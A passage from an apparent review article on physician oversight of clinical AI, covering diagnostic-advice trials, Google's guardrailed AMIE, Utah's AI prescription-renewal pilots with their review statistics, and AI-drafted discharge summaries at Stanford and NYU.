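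A bigger uncertainty is whether the colors would work on errors that an LLM makes by itself. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes on their own, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. If clinicians respond to a green light as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study seemed to respond to a citation, the light would make that error harder to catch.

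### Whether clinicians should stop checking better AI

In several of these experiments, the AI alone scored higher than the physicians who reviewed its advice. In an early and influential 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the adjusted benefit of using GPT-4 was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored far above both groups.

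| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Xu and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | 11.5% | about 33% | about 79% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The studies scored different things, so the figures can be compared only within a row. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between the AI and the assisted physicians could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues largely determined the AI's accuracy by their choice of images.

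In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from results like these that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence, which includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people alone were better than AI, but adding a person lowered results where AI alone was better.

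The essay partly blames algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust software even after learning it is more accurate. Two of its authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but its arithmetic is sound.

In the terms of the residual error formula, a review reduces errors only if it removes more than it adds:

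*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

In Chanda and colleagues' data, CORA alone made 92 errors, an error rate *p* of 12.5%. Physicians reviewing its advice corrected 31 of them, a detection rate *d* of about 34%. They also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions CORA got right, so *f* was 10.4%. Physicians with CORA therefore made 128 errors, more than CORA alone but fewer than the 215 that physicians made without it.

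With the same detection rate, the review would have reduced errors only if *f* had been below about 4.8%. If CORA's error rate had been 2%, the limit would have been about 0.7%. In 61 of the 67 lost decisions, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not accept the right one. Warning physicians about automation bias would not fix this and might make it worse.

These results are strong evidence against letting physicians freely overrule a better AI when both have the same written facts, but much weaker evidence about diagnosing patients in practice. In the trials, someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. Mrs Dunn's tool had no information about her calf, so its accuracy on complete written cases would not have helped her. A clinician at the bedside can catch errors caused by missing information, which none of these experiments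 could measure. The detection rate may therefore be higher in practice, although time pressure could lower it.

How researchers arrange the review matters too. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but their physicians scored within 2 to 5 points of the AI, compared with a gap of 16 points in the earlier trial. The custom system probably explains some of the difference. The physicians also had more experience with generative AI, since only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

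In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that doing better on measurable tasks does not always mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. He wants comparisons with real patients before AI replaces clinicians or clinicians working with AI. That is fair, but the claim that a physician's review protects patients should be tested the same way. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says physicians have to be in the loop and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from an LLM. He may be right about what patients want, but their preferences don't show which arrangement makes fewer errors.

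The essay's condition that AI be "consistently" better is also hard to meet. Sánchez describes a sepsis model in clinical use that was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that dropped all review might take a long time to notice such a problem. Reviewing a sample of cases could reveal it without letting every clinician replace a right answer with a wrong one.

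Dropping the individual check is easiest to defend for narrow tasks in which the software receives all the information it needs. Sánchez cites a 900-person trial of autonomous software that looks for diabetic eye disease. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 90.7% of people without it, and no specialist reread the results at the point of care. Diagnosing a breathless patient is different because the record may not yet contain the relevant finding.

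For open-ended diagnosis, hospitals could keep the review but change the grounds for an override. A physician with a finding that the software was not given, such as a swollen calf, could overrule it immediately, while one who disagrees on the same facts could ask a colleague first. In Chanda and colleagues' study, where all disagreements were of this second kind, the final answer differed from CORA's in 98 decisions where one of the two was right, and CORA was right in 67 of them. None of these trials tested such a rule, and its value would depend on whether the colleague gave an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

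## Physician release of AI-led consultations and prescriptions

In the experiments on diagnostic advice, physicians worked on a case with advice from the software. Some newer systems reverse these roles. The software interviews the patient, and a physician who has never met the patient then decides whether to release its conclusions. The physician depends on the software for most of the information about the case.

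### How guardrailed AMIE works

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM-based Google system that holds diagnostic conversations by text. In July 2025, Google researchers introduced guardrailed AMIE, a version that must not give patients individual medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* defines such advice as a diagnosis of the particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change.

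A consultation has five steps:

1. **Interview.** An agent asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history and medicines. When it has enough for a preliminary list of diagnoses, it asks further questions to choose between them. It then summarizes what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
2. **Guardrail.** A second agent screens every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet.
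3. **Note and plan.** A third agent writes a note in a standard medical format, covering the patient's account, objective findings, likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
4. **Review.** A primary care physician opens a screen with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message.
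5. **Release.** The physician sends the message, with or without edits, or asks for a follow-up consultation instead.

The physician can do the review hours after the interview. Some earlier services for real patients needed a clinician on standby. At Alan Health, a telehealth company, a general practitioner had to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

The transcript makes the review partly independent, because the physician can compare the note with what the patient wrote. If the note leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned, it will still be in the transcript. But if the software never asked about a symptom and the patient never mentioned it, the symptom will be missing from both the note and the transcript.

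### What the trial with simulated patients found

The Google team tested the design on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who had to follow the same ban on advice as AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

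| Share of cases | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |

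The comparison probably favors the software, because physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses during a consultation and the clinicians had no training in withholding them. The researchers warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these professions work in practice.

The editing results matter more for maker-checker review. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. In the rest of the plan, edits tended to worsen the choice of tests and improve the follow-up arrangements. In 43% of cases, the independent raters thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

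Reviewers were better at correcting hallucinations and did so consistently. Some errors in the notes could have mattered. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

By the residual error formula, the reviewers seem to have added more diagnostic errors than they removed. Other explanations are possible. AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with, so they had more room to get worse, and reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers also had no specific training and could not contact the patient directly. Even so, the trial provides little evidence that a physician's approval improves a good AI diagnosis.

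Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a complete consultation by text in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a physician could review five cases in the time three consultations take. The two times come from different studies, however, and a text consultation may take longer or shorter than an ordinary visit. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. If a physician must read every case, the number of physicians still limits how many patients the system can serve.

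### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is testing whether software can eventually release some prescriptions by itself. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive certain rules so companies can try out AI services. In several of the resulting pilots, physicians first approve every prescription before release, then review every one afterward, and finally review only a sample.

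The earliest pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software checks the prescription against the records of Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances.

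Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further by letting the software issue a first prescription. The pilot covers eight topical medicines for mild to moderate acne in adults. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app scores the acne from photographs taken at five angles and picks a treatment from the permitted list. In a separate pilot, Legion Health's software renews existing prescriptions and must pass a case to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

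| Pilot | Approved before release | Reviewed after release | Ongoing sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | None in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

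A hard stop is a finding, such as pregnancy, that should prevent the software from prescribing. Legion's pass marks come from the Utah Department of Commerce.

Accounts of the later stages differ. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says physicians will eventually check Nolla's sample monthly, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* says weekly. For Doctronic, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 reviews for each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in total.

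### Results from the renewal pilot

In May 2026, Utah published figures for Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually considered the renewal appropriate. Either the first or the second physician approved in 97% of cases.

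The 97% figure favors the software because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. A fairer test would also send a random share of the approved renewals to a second physician, who might object to some of them. The choice of figure matters because 97% would meet Nolla's pass mark of 95% but 91% would not, though both would fall short of Legion's.

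The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of these, or about 9% of all requests. Excess caution is the safer kind of mistake, but it can delay a patient's medicine.

The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, judging each renewal from the information the software had gathered. Suppose Mrs Dunn, who takes the anticoagulant apixaban, asks Doctronic to renew her ibuprofen. Both drugs are on the pilot's original list. The software should find the apixaban in her prescription records or by asking her. If the records are out of date and she forgets to mention it, the software will probably recommend renewal and the physician will probably agree, so a dangerous renewal will count as a success.

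Access to the patient's medical record would reduce this risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require this access. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the state's medical board, lists improved record requirements among later changes. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between physicians is a sensible benchmark for a judgment call, though physicians who see the same information can miss the same things.

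About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from disagreements between its software and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state has started an independent evaluation. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal before release, so the pilot had not yet tested the software without that protection.

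### What a run of clean reviews can prove

Suppose physicians review *n* prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a fairly good system can have a lucky run. If the software makes errors at a rate *q* and the cases are independent, the chance that none of the *n* prescriptions contains an error is:

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* for which this chance is 5%. If the error rate were any higher, a clean run would be less likely still. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a reasonably large *n* the bound is approximately:

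*q* = 3/*n*

After 100 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. The actual rate may be much lower, but these cases alone aren't enough to show that.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a fraction *d* of errors, a run of *n* cases can look clean and still contain errors, and the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). With a detection rate of 60%, the bound is 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500.

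| Cases with no error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

Under Nolla's rules, the company can move on from the first 100 patients even if physicians disagree with 5 of the prescriptions. If all 5 disagreements were software errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 10%, even if the reviewers caught every error. Some disagreements may only reflect a preference between two suitable creams, so the state would need to know the reason for each one as well as the total.

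The rule about hard stops is stricter but may rest on very few cases. If only 5 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the software, catching all 5 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. The other 95 patients provide no evidence about missed stops. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can include as many pregnant or immunosuppressed patients as the company likes, so they can measure the miss rate better than the first 100 customers can, but they can't show whether real patients answer the questions truthfully.

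The cases also have to be independent and resemble those that come later. Doctronic says many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the software misinterprets a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake at each renewal, so three correct renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than three for different patients. The company's list also has about 190 drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly across them, each drug would be tested little more than once, and a good overall result could hide a problem with one drug. Reviewing 250 cases per drug class would therefore be much more informative.

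### Rare harms and new versions

A low error rate can still include a few errors that cause severe harm. If the software caused one severe injury in every 10,000 renewals, Doctronic's first 1,250 cases would have about a 12% chance of including at least one, so the pilot would most likely look safe. To put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such injuries, reviewers would need to find none in about 30,000 cases, or in 50,000 if they caught only 60% of the errors that cause them.

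No physician is likely to read 50,000 prescriptions for this purpose. The state could get better evidence by testing the software on cases designed to be dangerous, such as a patient on an anticoagulant who asks for ibuprofen. It could also follow patients through pharmacy, hospital and death records, because a prescription that looks reasonable on review may still cause a bleed a month later. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, but the company may not learn of them, because a patient who bleeds after a renewal may go to a hospital where staff don't know about the pilot.

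Updating the software creates a separate problem, because the earlier reviews tested the old version. Doctronic's proposal to the state includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training. Its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after physicians found it overcautious. This might well help patients, but the tuned version would approve renewals that the old one passed to physicians, and there are no earlier approvals of those cases to review.

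In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello raises a related concern that companies may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. One remedy is to run the new version on old cases and have physicians read every case in which its decision changed. But old transcripts can't show how the new version would conduct the interview, so after a major update, the pilot should probably go back to physician approval before release for a while.

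Sampled review can detect a bad update, but may do so slowly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises the error rate to 2%. A 10% sample would contain 100 renewals, about 2 of them wrong. If physicians catch 60% of errors, there is a 30% chance that they find none that month. About 18 other wrong renewals would go unreviewed. The number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage. If the software handled only 100 renewals a month, a 10% sample would be 10 cases, and finding no errors in them would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate.

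Sampling works better when it is partly targeted. Physicians could read every renewal of the riskiest drugs and every case the software nearly escalated, along with a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because only it could reveal errors nobody had thought to look for.

### Before or after release

Physician approval before release can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the pharmacy, while review afterwards can only limit the harm. How much it limits the harm depends on the drug. If Nolla's software picks too strong an acne cream, the patient may have a week of redness and peeling before a physician reads the case and changes the treatment. If Doctronic's software renews Mrs Dunn's ibuprofen, she could have a serious bleed in the week before a physician reviews it.

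In both cases a pharmacist still sees the prescription before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic's agreement requires AI-produced renewals to be labelled as such for pharmacists, who can send them to a physician. This is a useful extra check, especially since the pharmacy may have a record of the anticoagulant. The agreement lists the share of renewals that pharmacists query as a performance measure but doesn't set a level that should concern the state. A low share could mean that the renewals are good or that pharmacists are too busy to question them.

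### The argument over loosening

The case for loosening physician release begins with patients who now wait for care or go without it. Doctronic's proposal says all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. KDXU reports Nolla's estimates that only about 10% of Utahns with active acne ever see a dermatologist and that the average wait for an appointment is 61 days. These are the companies' figures, but the shortage is real and may get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive of Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

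Cost is another reason. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, while HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist visit at $150 to $300. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. Companies could hardly keep these prices if a physician had to read every case carefully, and patients who can't afford a visit may get no treatment. Running out of blood pressure tablets could be more dangerous for a patient than an occasional unsuitable renewal.

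Physicians' own practice also weakens the case for reading everything. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If that is the alternative, software that asks about side effects and interactions every time may be an improvement. However, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits in its three-month update, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

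Opponents dispute that renewals are routine. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. It also says that rates of agreement with physicians do not by themselves establish that the software is safe to use independently, and the statistical limits support this. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it doesn't address the later stages that worried the board.

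The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Supporters could reply that medicine also supervises trainees less as they prove themselves, and Utah's slides mention a "digital residency" as one possible model. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a fault in the software can affect every similar patient until someone finds it, whereas a trainee who makes a mistake usually harms one patient and learns from it. Software can also change overnight after an update, unlike a trainee.

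Federal regulators may not provide another check, because the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah has made some changes since the dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose will oversee the prescription reviews.

The arguments for loosening physician review are strongest for products like Nolla's, which has a short list of creams whose side effects are mostly mild and visible. They are much weaker for a list of 190 drugs that includes anticoagulants, because a few hundred good renewals of allergy tablets are very little evidence about anticoagulants. Utah could let each group of drugs advance separately and keep requiring approval before release for the dangerous ones until there is enough evidence about them. Some physicians would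 be kept busy for longer, but they could stop reading the renewals least likely to hurt anyone sooner.

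## Checking AI-drafted discharge documents

A pharmacist can question an unsuitable prescription because it names the drug, but a discharge summary can cause harm by failing to mention one, such as Mrs Dunn's stopped ibuprofen.

### From the chart to the next clinician

A team at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, watched resident doctors write discharge summaries by hand before building a drafting tool. Goldsmith (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, reports that the doctors drew on admission notes, ward round entries, specialist reviews, operation notes and test results. About 80% of the data in a record is free text, so the software has to find most of the facts in prose.

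Someone also has to decide which documents the software reads. The Imperial team left out some nursing notes and notes from board rounds (short staff meetings about each patient) because the doctors considered them less directly useful. This keeps clutter out of the draft, but it also keeps out any fact that appears only in an excluded note.

The LLM then writes the draft, often in several passes. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, Stanford's tool, MedAgentBrief, starts from the admission note and the latest progress note, revises the draft using the other notes in date order, then cross-checks it and adds citations. An older tool at NYU Langone Health in New York couldn't fit a whole chart into the model at once, so it summarized each note, then each day, then the differences between days. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025)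 say in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Each layer can also drop facts that the next layer can't recover.

The doctor compares the draft with the notes, ideally by following links from each statement to its source, then edits and signs it. Once released, the document goes to the next clinician, who might be a family doctor, a specialist or a nursing home doctor. That clinician is the last person who could notice an error, but often can't see the hospital's notes.

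Doctors' own summaries have similar faults. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which conventional reports were often incomplete, late or without a usable plan. A fair test of an AI draft therefore compares it with real summaries by busy doctors.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reader can check a false statement in the draft against its source. If the junior doctor questions the conversation about bleeding risk in Mrs Dunn's draft, a link should lead to a note, and the note will not mention it. The draft leaves out the ibuprofen, so there is no sentence to question and no link to follow. To find the omission, the doctor has to start from the chart and check whether each important fact is in the draft. That takes longer than checking the draft's sentences, partly because most of a chart rightly stays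 out of the summary.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' charts. Most comments were positive, but when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The true difference may be larger, since physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

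Some false statements are also easy to miss. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a children's emergency department, where doctors edited AI drafts during live care. The drafts contained 22 additions that the record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%). The software had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only 6 (27%).

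A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably hard to notice because the result is still a real medical term that fits the sentence. In Mrs Dunn's notes, "PE" means pulmonary embolism, the clot in her lung. A draft could expand it to "pleural effusion", fluid around the lung, and the sentence would still read well but no longer give the reason for her anticoagulant. A change in severity can be missed in the same way. One summary in the chart review study described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate".

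Doctors in the children's trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so a hospital that only counted edits would have thought the review was careful. Some mistakes remained, though most were minor. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, 59 of which came from the ordinary template. But the other 58, which were AI-assisted, are too few to rule out a serious error in up to about 5% of cases.

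### Four items to compare with the chart

No doctor with eleven other summaries waiting will reread a whole chart, so it makes sense to concentrate on the facts that the next clinician will act on. iatroX's *AI Discharge Summaries* offers a list of such facts. The company sells clinical AI and promotes its own product as a way to verify documents, but the list is sensible. Four items on it deserve a separate comparison with the source:

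| Item | Where to look | What may be wrong in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Medicines on admission and the prescribing record at discharge | A stopped drug is missing, or a new dose has no reason |
| Pending results | Tests ordered but not yet reported | The test is missing, or nobody is responsible for the result |
| Follow-up | Referrals, appointments and recommendations in scan reports | A task has no date or no owner |
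| Diagnostic uncertainty | The latest senior and specialist notes | A possible diagnosis has become a definite one |

For Mrs Dunn, the first comparison takes about a minute. Ibuprofen is on her admission list but not in her discharge prescriptions, so the doctor knows to look for a reason and add that reason to the summary. The third comparison would show whether the summary mentions the nodule and the scan due in three months.

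Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to check because the record has no list of doubts. They appear in words such as "likely" or "cannot exclude", which summaries tend to omit. A family doctor who reads "pneumonia" instead of "probable pneumonia" may be slower to reconsider when the patient fails to improve.

The kind of check should also depend on the part of the document. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, while omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and examination. If newer models show the same pattern, doctors should check the plan sentence by sentence and compare the history with the original notes. In the nursing simulations described earlier, checklists helped most when they named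 the exact item to verify, which is some reason to expect targeted checks to help here too.

### Stanford's pilot in live use

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief from August 1 to October 11, 2025, on a 24-bed unit where all the physicians were attending hospitalists (fully trained doctors who specialize in hospital patients). The tool wrote only the hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. Every night it produced a new draft for each patient, and every morning the physicians received the drafts by secure email. They could use, edit or ignore them.

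Over ten weeks, the tool wrote 1,274 drafts for patients who had 384 discharges in total. The 11 physicians used AI text in 219 (57%) of the final summaries. They also gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, and *Physician Reported Safety Outcomes AI Generated Hospital Course* reports omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

Physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited drafts as having no potential for harm. *MedAgentBrief development and prospective real-world evaluation of an LLM-based hospital course summarizer*, the team's conference abstract, reports that 11 others could have caused mild harm, although physicians thought this unlikely for nine of them, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

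In the draft rated moderate, an omission made a true statement misleading. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished the nine-day treatment course and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent investigators later decided that the draft posed no risk.

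Physicians mostly described three kinds of omission: plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis or alternative diagnoses, and details that the draft mentioned but did not emphasize enough. The researchers note that physicians could identify these omissions on review and that none altered immediate management. This is reassuring about the reported omissions, but the feedback does not include any that physicians missed.

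The tool wrote its drafts at midnight and read only notes that physicians had already signed, so the last draft could not include a decision from the morning of discharge, when doctors often settle the final medicines. A physician who made that decision would probably remember to add it, but one who took over the patient that morning might not.

The time savings were small. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time on each summary and two spent more. The largest saving was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, and it could be due to chance. Yet nearly a third of physicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The researchers think revising a draft felt easier than writing from scratch. The logs covered only time spent in the discharge summary, so they may also have missed time that physicians saved by reading less of the chart. Reading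 less of the chart would also make it harder for physicians to find omissions in the draft.

Among the ten physicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The change was statistically significant, though two physicians reported more burnout. Average mental workload did not change significantly, and it rose for three physicians. The pilot had no comparison group, so the drop in burnout may have come from an easier month on the ward or the pleasure of taking part in something new, rather than from the tool. The result is promising for a tool that physicians can easily ignore, but the sample is very small.

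### What self-rated safety can and can't establish

The 88% figure describes the drafts before review. Nobody systematically compared the signed summaries with the charts, so the figure doesn't measure the errors that remained after review. The pilot therefore gives little information about how well physicians checked the drafts, even though it took place in live care.

Physicians also gave feedback unevenly, rating 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not (7%). If they ignored some drafts because those were poor, the worst drafts are underrepresented in the ratings. But they may equally have ignored good drafts because they had already written their own summary, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

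Self-rating is weakest for omissions. If physicians noticed an omission in only 60% of the drafts that had one, the true share of drafts with omissions would be about 42% instead of 25%. Physicians reported no severe harm, but even if they missed nothing, finding none in 100 drafts is consistent with a rate of up to 3%, by the formula used for the Utah pilots.

Review also depends on how well the physician knows the patient. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge. In one case, a draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia, which she might have left out and the family doctor needed to know about. But a doctor who has just met the patient is also the least able to notice what the draft lacks, so the drafts may be most useful when review is weakest.

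Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in routine use for six more months and switched it off in April 2026, before a similar tool from its record-software supplier arrived. The pilot's results may not apply to the replacement, which may read different notes and omit different information. François Grolleau, the paper's corresponding author, and his colleagues plan to develop a system for evaluating such vendor tools.

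### What doctors do to a draft in three minutes

Small and colleagues tested edited AI drafts in a simulation at NYU Langone. They used 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two versions of the hospital course, one written by the patient's own doctors and one drafted by an LLM tool from Epic, a record-software company. Ten resident doctors spent 10 minutes with each chart and then had 3 minutes to improve each version, without knowing which one the LLM had drafted.

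The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. They added an average of 197 characters to the AI versions and 359 to the doctors' versions. Less editing can mean that a draft is better or that its faults are harder to see, and the second part of the study suggests that both were true.

Senior hospitalists, who also didn't know the source, compared the edited versions. They rated the AI versions clearly more complete, which suggests that the residents added less partly because less was missing. The hospitalists saw no difference in confabulations (the team's word for hallucinations and other erroneous entries) in 129 of 200 comparisons. They preferred the doctors' version in 52 and the AI version in 19. Most of these differences were slight, and the hospitalists attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and muddled sequences of events.

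Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. The residents may only have missed errors already in the drafts, which would be less serious but leave the next doctor no better off. The team did not count confabulations before editing, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the study. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, add that the short chart review and unfamiliar patients may have made subtle errors harder to catch. A doctor who had treated the patient might catch more, but doctors who take over a ward at the weekend are in much the same position as the residents.

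After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI drafts to the original note. William Small, the lead author, said in Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that clinicians need to know that AI can persuade them its text is correct. The links should help doctors catch hallucinations by making sources faster to find, if doctors read the linked notes. In the dermatology experiment with cited passages, physicians often took a citation as support for a wrong answer. The links also don't help doctors find information missing from the draft.

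Editing can also make a good draft worse. In a Korean study described in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. Their notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness when they wrote alone and 4.23 when they wrote with an AI draft, but the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34. The loss is small, and a physician may reasonably cut detail to make a note readable, but some cuts evidently removed information the raters wanted.

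### Unedited drafts against doctors' own summaries

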